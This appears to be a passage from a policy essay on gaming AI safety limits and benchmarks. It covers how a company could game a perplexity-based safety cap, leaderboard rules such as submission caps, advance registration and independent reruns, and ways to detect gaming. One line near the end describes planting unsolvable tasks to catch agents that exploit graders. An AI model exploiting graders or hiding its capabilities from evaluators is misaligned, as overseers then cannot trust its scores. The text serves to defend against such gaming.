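A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If it gives the correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a safety limit would set a minimum. Perplexity has advantages for this purpose because it needs no expert-written questions, people produce new text every day, and the score changes gradually.

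Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

A company could game such a limit by adjusting a model to give the correct word a probability of 25% instead of 50%, while still ranking that word first. The perplexity would double, but if the model always writes its top choice, its answers would be the same. A company could also stop improving text prediction just short of the limit and use the computing it saved for reinforcement learning, better tools or larger teams of agents. The model could then become much better at cyberattacks while its perplexity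 stayed the same.

Inspectors with access to the model could detect the crude adjustment by rescaling the probabilities. They could also choose the text themselves, keep it secret until the test and measure the model before its later training. These checks wouldn't answer Kaplan's objection that perplexity misses some abilities. A safer rule would combine perplexity with tests of dangerous skills and require more safeguards if a model crossed the threshold on any measure. A company would then have to hide its progress on every measure at once, though each extra test would need the same upkeep as any other benchmark.

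### What each rule can stop

| Rule | What it limits | What it misses | Who must enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions | Repeated attempts on one leaderboard | Private trials elsewhere | The leaderboard's operator |
| Advance registration | Dropping bad results or changing the setup afterwards | Trial runs before registering | A regulator, or leaderboards acting together |
| Standard setup | Unequal conditions | Training for the standard setup | The benchmark's maintainers |
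| Full disclosure | Hidden versions and results | Tests that nobody else knows about | The operator, or an auditor with access to company records |
| Independent reruns | Swapped models and undisclosed setups | Training towards the test; flaws in a shared grader | An evaluator with its own funding |

A cap requires few resources, and its effect is predictable. In the earlier example, cutting the number of versions from 27 to 3 reduces the expected gain due to luck from 20 points to 8. But the operator has to impose the cap on large developers, and Arena also sells evaluations to some of them.

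Advance registration would require a developer to state which model it will test, on which benchmarks and with what setup, before it sees any results. On a public benchmark, the developer can get around this by running the test privately and registering only if it likes the score. Registration works much better when only an outside evaluator holds the questions, as in the sealed tests that Wohnig and colleagues propose, which would also produce a signed record of each run.

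Benchmarks should allow both standard and adapted setups. Maintainers can require a standard score from everyone and let developers publish an adapted score next to it, with the software and computing cost. That would help smaller competitors. Wohnig and colleagues cite reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on ARC-AGI.

Independent reruns catch the most gaming, but they are expensive, so an evaluator could rerun a random tenth of published results. If an inflated score is worth $1 million to a company and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $10 million for the company to expect to lose money by inflating the score. Bad publicity may be a large enough penalty for a company about to raise money. For scores used to decide whether a model is safe to release, a regulator would do better to pay to rerun every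 result.

None of these rules does much to stop developers from training models towards a test. Countering that takes new questions in varied styles, so rules against gaming can reduce the upkeep a benchmark needs but can't replace it.

### How to tell whether the rules work

Arena could test its own rules with data it already has. For each released model, it could compare the score from before release with a score based only on later votes, and check whether the drop grows with the number of versions the developer tried. If luck is the main problem, the drop should average about 15 points for developers that tried ten equally good versions and zero for those that tried one. Under a cap of three versions, it should shrink to about 8 points. With around 50 models in each group, the averages would be accurate to within a few points. Publishing the comparison would settle much of the argument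 between LMArena and Singh and colleagues.

An evaluator could check for selective reporting by running the benchmarks that companies left out of their announcements. If companies' models do much worse against rivals on those benchmarks than on the advertised ones, the companies are hiding bad results. The gap should narrow once registration begins. Maintainers could check for grader exploits by planting a few tasks with no honest solution and counting how many agents pass them.

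A regulator should also count how many safety tests companies run. If a disclosure rule works, more bad results will become public, but a company can also comply by testing less. The published scores would then be less misleading, even though the public would learn less about the danger.
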